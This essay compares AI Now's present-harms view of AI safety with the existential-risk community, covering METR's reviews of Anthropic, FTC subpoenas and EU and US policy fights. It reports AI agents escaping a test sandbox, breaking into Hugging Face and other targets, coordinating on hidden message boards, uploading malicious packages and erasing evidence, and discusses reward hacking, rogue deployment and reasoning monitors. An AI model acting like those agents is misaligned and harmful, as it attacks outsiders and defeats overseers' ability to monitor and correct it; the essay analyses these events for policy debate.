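At Bletchley, Kak asked whether evaluators would have the incentives and resources to be independent, and the "access, transparency and legal protections" to do their work. METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models for dangerous abilities, published three reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026 that allow a partial answer.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their 20 October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any passage, and did neither. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling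 out misalignment".

By then another METR team had far more access, under a new arrangement that Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described as employee-like. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw internal data on computing power, benchmark scores and how staff used AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

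METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the acceleration came from AI doing AI research. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

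This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR had secured the right to disclose the extent of the redactions, so readers know how much is missing. They can check only the public part of the case, which is less decisive. On the benchmark index that METR used, Anthropic's rate of improvement had risen by a factor of 1.9, but the factor fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, inferred that the hidden evidence makes the case stronger, and he may be right, but outsiders can't confirm it.

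A parliamentary request for the unredacted report also failed. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for it in late November. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title sent that day, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and said the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety.

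On Kak's test, METR does well on access and reasonably well on independence. It published conclusions that embarrassed its host, which is better evidence of independence than any policy on conflicts of interest. It does badly on transparency, and deeper access seems to have made that worse, because an evaluator who sees more secrets has more to leave out. METR also works at the company's invitation. It can tell the public that a threshold may have been crossed, but it cannot make Anthropic act. Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model, which David Reed, a Conservative MP, asked ministers about in November, was the company's own choice.

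### Subpoenas under existing law

The FTC, Kak's former employer, can investigate AI companies without their consent. On 14 October 2026 it sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi's *Scoop* (2026) first reported for Axios. These subpoenas compel a company to hand over documents, often ahead of a lawsuit. Each is more than 50 pages long, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Sends Civil Investigative Demands to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays Axios's account. The agency wants records of security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. It also plans to make executives testify.

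Kak and her allies asked for this kind of enforcement in 2023. The FTC is investigating possible violations of consumer protection law, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company advertises a product as safe while its own records show otherwise, the agency can pursue the company without a new AI law from Congress.

The investigation has found nothing yet, and it falls far short of placing the burden of proof on developers. The FTC is asking about incidents that have already happened, the pattern of enforcement that AI Now's study criticised. A focus on misleading claims may also miss the people Kak most wants to protect, such as the patient in the example, who never bought the coverage tool or saw an advertisement for it. AI Now likewise argued in 2024 that rules on deceptive marketing were not enough for systems that powerful organisations use on less powerful people.

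### From "safety" to "security"

While Kak was trying to extend the word "safety" to hospitals and workplaces, governments were moving away from it. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on threats such as weapons development, cyberattacks and crime. The summits after Bletchley also dropped the word from their titles, becoming the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026. A new title does not prove that the subject has changed, and "action" and "impact" could easily include the harms Kak cares about. "Security" is narrower because it points to hostile states and criminals rather than to an insurer using a legal product badly.

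In their paper, published two months after the institute was renamed, Khlaaf and Myers West give AI Now's answer to this line of thinking. They argue that national security does not justify looser standards, and that general-purpose models in defence systems should meet the same requirements as any other equipment on which lives depend. They were writing about the United States, so applying their argument to the British institute is an inference.

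The word has since returned to official use. Elmore told Parliament in December 2026 that the prime minister would put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies. But Elmore's answer dealt with frontier models, security risks and keeping humans in control, much as the organisers at Bletchley had, and did not mention denied healthcare.

### Is the definition too broad?

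Kak's definition of "AI safety" covers refused insurance claims, lost privacy and engineered pandemics, which may make it too broad to guide anyone's work. Each problem needs different experts, and an institute with a fixed budget has to choose between them. AI Now's study suggests dividing the work among regulators, since AI Now looked for different rules at different points in the supply chain and did not assume that one agency would enforce them all. Aircraft and drugs both require proof of safety before sale, but different regulators evaluate them. Kak's definition works better as a principle for many regulators than as the mandate of one.

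The other objection, that some dangers may arise before a company releases anything, is harder to answer. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also still being tested. A rule that takes effect at the point of sale would come too late in either case.

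Kak's principle can be extended to cover this. A lab that sets agents to work on its own code is using AI, and evaluators could examine that use as they would a hospital's. Under the drug model, a company must clear its plans with the FDA before it gives an experimental drug to the first volunteer, years before any sale. The equivalent for AI would be requiring a company to get permission before it runs a sufficiently capable model internally.

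But AI Now's preference for regulating applications points the other way. AI Now reasoned, correctly, that nobody can foresee every harm a base model might cause. Evaluators don't need a complete list of harms to check whether a model can break out of a test environment or help someone make a biological weapon, and it is much better to test for those few abilities in a laboratory than to discover them after the model is in use, for example in a hospital.

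## Where do Kak and the x-risk community disagree, and where do they agree?

Kak has rarely argued directly with the x-risk community. At Bletchley she shared a room with executives from frontier labs and criticised the concentration of power in their industry, but none of them seems to have published a reply. When she appeared before Congress in 2024 and 2025, nobody from the x-risk community testified alongside her. Alexander's blog post addresses the charge of a corporate plot, which Kak has not clearly made.

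Kak and the x-risk community mostly exchange views through journalists and allies. In the summer and autumn of 2026, Democracy Now! interviewed Kak and Gebru, and three people who fear losing control of AI: Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the Montreal researcher David Krueger, and Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The interviews were separate, so the guests did not have to respond to each other.

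A New York Times roundtable in October on rules for AI companies came closer to a debate. Kate Brennan, a senior director at the AI Now Institute, took part, and the institute says she moved the conversation from "abstract risk" to the harms of companies "willing to gamble with our lives and our economy". Jacob Coxon had used almost the same phrase when he resigned from Anthropic, but he was talking about extinction.

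### "Janky" AI and the Hugging Face break-in

Kak and the x-risk community disagree mainly about whether catastrophic risk is speculative. In 2023 The Atlantic ran Lowrey's interview with Kak under the headline "AI Isn't Omnipotent. It's Janky." On the view that AI is shoddy and unreliable, regulators had good reason to inspect the products already on sale and much less reason to plan for a machine takeover.

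The events of July 2026 were a hard test of this view. OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could hack. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes a set of 898 exercises, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. The agents escaped their closed test environment, broke into Hugging Face, and gained access to five datasets that they apparently expected to contain solutions.

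The scale became clear only in late August. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article for The Nation, Futrelle (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents had coordinated through secret message boards they built themselves. Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that around 700 took part in the hack itself and that agents tried to hide or erase the evidence.

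Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts for METR. They concluded that the agents had broken in to learn about a check on their answers that OpenAI never ran. Software that reads agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but OpenAI was not running it during the test.

Futrelle lists later hacks of four companies by Anthropic's agents and one by Meta's. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had hit RubyGems, a code repository that programmers across the industry rely on. Researchers who uncovered the incident said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages, while OpenAI called their actions "benign". Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026) reports that by late September, OpenAI's agents had also got into the portal of Australia's public health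 insurance programme.

These agents were both janky and dangerous. They spent a lot of effort on a check that did not exist, and Futrelle notes that they showed no superhuman intelligence. But they were also persistent, well organised and good enough at hacking to break into a real company. Kak was right that AI systems are unreliable, but unreliability is no longer a reason to doubt that they are powerful. Axios reported that in the same period an unreleased OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics.

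In October, Gebru still drew the older contrast between superintelligent and faulty systems. She told Democracy Now! that technology leaders were marketing "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" systems when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable" ones. After the Hugging Face break-in, a faulty system is no longer the reassuring alternative. Human extinction is still a forecast, and one break-in cannot establish how likely it is, but agents have now repeatedly escaped their developer's control and attacked outsiders.

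Kak does not seem to have commented on the break-in. Democracy Now! interviewed her on 27 August, the day after METR published its findings, but its summary quotes her on Meta, regulation and technology executives. AI Now's explanation of the incident comes from her colleagues Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov, and she may not agree with all of it.

### A control problem or bad security?

Krueger thinks such incidents are "what we should expect", given how little developers understand their models and how primitive their control methods are. In Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI, Expert Urges Governments* (2026), he called for moratoriums to stop AI from becoming more powerful. Tegmark called the OpenAI agent a "canary in the coal mine".

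Cotra went further, writing that the Hugging Face incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cases of misbehaviour known six months earlier. Those were mostly "reward hacks", in which a model gets a high score in a way its testers did not intend. She expected abilities to advance very quickly and was not sure another warning this clear would come before it was too late. Her percentage expresses alarm and is not a measurement, since nobody knows how far away a takeover is.

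Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, blamed the same incident on negligence. In Amanpour and Company's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she said OpenAI had trained agents to hack and to collaborate, given them an impossible task and hacking tools, and left them unmonitored in an insecure environment. She saw no need to explain the result by the agents' intent. Their talk of sacrifice for the collective had disturbed many readers, but it reminded her of old hacker message boards, and she wanted to know what data they had learned from. She argued that calling the agents "rogue" excused OpenAI and advertised its models as unstoppable.

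In July she had pointed out to TIME, in remarks listed by the AI Now Institute, that the sandbox was never truly sealed because it let agents connect to a service for downloading software packages. An academic quoted by Northeastern University (2026) also blamed a badly configured sandbox. Milanov told the New York Times in October that standard cybersecurity was the companies' responsibility. He had already told Politico that leaving the industry to regulate itself and ensure alignment would "never be reliable enough to replace proper safety".

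The two explanations lead to different predictions, though neither side has stated them in this form. If the problem is bad security, break-ins should become rare once labs secure their sandboxes and turn on their monitors, and they should stay rare however capable the models become. If the problem is control, those precautions will work for a while and then start to fail, because more capable agents will find gaps that engineers missed and may learn to keep their plans out of the reasoning that monitors read.

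The missing monitors strongly support Khlaaf's account of this break-in. The similar cases at other companies fit both explanations, because the labs may share careless habits as well as training methods. But a security gap matters only if an agent can find it and is disposed to exploit it. Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why they attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, a point stressed in a PBS NewsHour report carried by Iowa PBS.

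Khlaaf answers that the agents were pursuing the objective OpenAI had trained them to pursue. That is close to what the x-risk community fears, because its standard scenario requires only a badly specified goal, not consciousness or malice. The attempts to erase evidence also pose a problem for a purely security-based account, because monitoring works less well on a system that hides what it does.

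The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. When asked, Khlaaf agreed that people could build AI with a runaway, catastrophic effect, and compared it to Chernobyl. She said the cause would be negligence, not the machine's intelligence. The cause affects the remedy. Negligence calls for inspections, liability and engineering standards. But if nobody yet knows how to control such systems, even a diligent company should not build them.

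Khlaaf also said she had never seen AI companies or safety groups propose regulation as strict as that of nuclear power. This is unfair to many of them. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence would need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the moratoriums Krueger wants are stricter than nuclear rules, which let companies build plants. Her complaint is fairer about what companies have since been willing to accept. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored one of the main state laws on catastrophic AI risk, told his followers that technology firms have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states.

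Khlaaf and the x-risk community also disagree about who could repeat the attack. Futrelle warned that malicious people could direct a similar swarm at government websites or the controllers that run water filtration plants. Khlaaf replied to a similar worry that such an operation costs millions of dollars, that states could already hire human hackers, and that openly available models that can hack had not led to a surge of expensive attacks. That is reasonable for now, but it offers little reassurance about the next few years because the cost of running a given level of AI has been falling quickly.

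### The critics of the industry divide

On 14 September 2026, two left-wing American publications gave their readers opposite advice about tech executives' warnings of existential risk. In The Intercept, *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) repeated the claim that such warnings divert attention from existing harms. Lennard declined to guess whether executives such as Altman and Amodei meant what they said, but wrote that talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way" to avoid the known harms, whatever they believed. She found the timing suspicious because the executives raised the alarm just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

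In The Nation, Futrelle criticised progressives who had dismissed the same warnings as marketing. He asked how an employee who attacked his company as he left could be advertising it. He concluded that the right response was to be afraid and "regulate aggressively". He was hardly friendlier to the companies than Lennard was, and he complained that most of Amodei's proposals were voluntary and barely mentioned government.

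Bourgon took an intermediate position. He told Democracy Now! that there were many reasons to be cynical about the chief executives, but that he thought they sincerely feared losing control.

Lennard's argument about timing does not depend on motive, so Futrelle's question does not undermine it. But the argument implies that the alarm should have weakened the campaigns she mentions, and there was little sign of that in the autumn. In October Mamdani backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centres. After the November elections, a roundtable that included AI Now's data centre fellow appeared under a headline saying Americans had voted down "data centers, AI and oligarchy". The headline came from a sympathetic newsletter, and the campaigns might have done even better without the talk of extinction, but the public had not forgotten about data centres after two months of intense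 alarm.

### Campaigns on the same side

The two camps wanted the same change to European law in 2023. An early draft of the EU's AI Act regulated AI mainly according to its use, which would have left general-purpose models largely outside the strictest rules. AI Now argued in an April brief that such models carry risks of their own, and that their developers should not be able to pass all responsibility to the businesses that build on them. The Future of Life Institute lobbied in Brussels for the Act to cover the same models.

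AI Now wanted to protect people from flaws that spread from one model into hundreds of products. The Future of Life Institute also worried about models that might become uncontrollable. The law the EU adopted in 2024 addressed some of both groups' concerns. It puts basic duties on developers of general-purpose models and further duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk", a term that covers threats to both fundamental rights and public safety. The 2023 brief also shows that AI Now's later interest in regulating applications never meant leaving the underlying models unregulated.

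Both sides also opposed the proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Kak testified against it to a House subcommittee on 21 May 2025, and the House passed the budget bill containing it the next day. The Future of Life Institute opposed the ban too, and Amodei argued in the New York Times that it was too blunt. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Kak was defending laws that protect children and workers, while people worried about catastrophe wanted to save state bills on frontier models. The ban threatened both, so the two sides could oppose it without agreeing on priorities.

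In remarks republished by the AI Now Institute, Kak welcomed a broader and more diverse coalition for regulation and said shared anxieties were creating new "solidarities". But she added that people can easily agree on what they don't want, and that "the harder question" is what they do want.

The Hugging Face incident produced a more positive kind of agreement. Khlaaf complained that a lone researcher who released a destructive computer worm would face serious consequences, while OpenAI had escaped them. Within a month, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an AI safety group, sued OpenAI over the break-in (Sunil, 2026, *OpenAI sued over AI agents’ alleged hack of Hugging Face*). Khlaaf and Bores both want mandatory outside audits, and Khlaaf would also stop companies from choosing their auditors or deciding what the auditors see. According to the AI Now Institute, she told the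 New York Times that inspectors of aircraft and nuclear systems get access despite trade secrets, and that AI companies could allow the same. METR's experience with redactions gives the x-risk community good reason to agree.

### Separate declarations and assemblies

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. The Future of Life Institute lists the declaration among its projects on the podcast page for *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control (with Max Tegmark)*. The declaration's 42 featured organisations include Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign on existential risk, as well as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Public Citizen and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

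AI Now is not among the 42 organisations that endorsed the declaration. Organisations stay off such lists for many reasons, and Kak or a colleague could have signed as an individual. But unions and consumer groups with concerns close to Kak's did join, so a focus on present harms was no obstacle.

AI Now built its own coalition. On 19 October it hosted the People's AI Assembly in New York with More Perfect Union, a progressive media organisation. The speakers included Mamdani; Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when Kak worked there; and the writers Arundhati Roy, Karen Hao and Naomi Klein. Mamdani argued that the rapid spread of AI was not inevitable and that public officials should hold the companies to account. The Future of Life Institute has a separate project, the Pro-Human Assembly.

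Kak had already explained why AI Now would want a public meeting like this. In an interview quoted by the AI Now Institute, she said her institute had concentrated on government policy but had learned that this would fail unless people built power "from below". People had to see AI as affecting their "material lives", she said. X-risk campaigners also need public pressure, but they have to persuade people to act on a danger most of them have not yet felt.

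### Where the policies diverge

People can support a moratorium on new data centres for different reasons. Krueger wants to halt the growth of AI's computing power, and a moratorium would help. Many residents who support one are worried about their water, electricity bills or neighbourhoods. If a company moved its project from New York to Texas, those New Yorkers would get what they wanted, but Krueger would gain almost nothing. A worldwide limit on training larger models would satisfy him much better, but existing data centres would keep running and insurers could still use today's models to refuse claims.

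Kak and the x-risk community would disagree more sharply about competition policy. Kak wants governments to reduce the power of the few firms that control AI. Someone trying to slow an AI race may prefer fewer labs, because five companies are easier to inspect than fifty and can more easily agree to stop. That person might therefore support measures such as the antitrust waiver the labs have sought, which could entrench the concentration Kak opposes. Not everyone who fears extinction would accept that concentration, since some want no company to build superintelligence.

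Alignment research matters much less to Kak's programme than to the x-risk community's. If researchers learned to make every model do exactly what its owner intended, they would remove much of the danger that Cotra describes. But the same few companies would still own the models, and their customers could still use them against other people.

The next fight over state laws could also split the alliance that won in 2025. If Congress offered strict federal audits of frontier models in return for cancelling state AI laws, someone who thinks catastrophe is likely within a few years might reasonably accept. Kak would probably refuse, judging by her testimony, because the deal would remove state protections for patients, children and workers.
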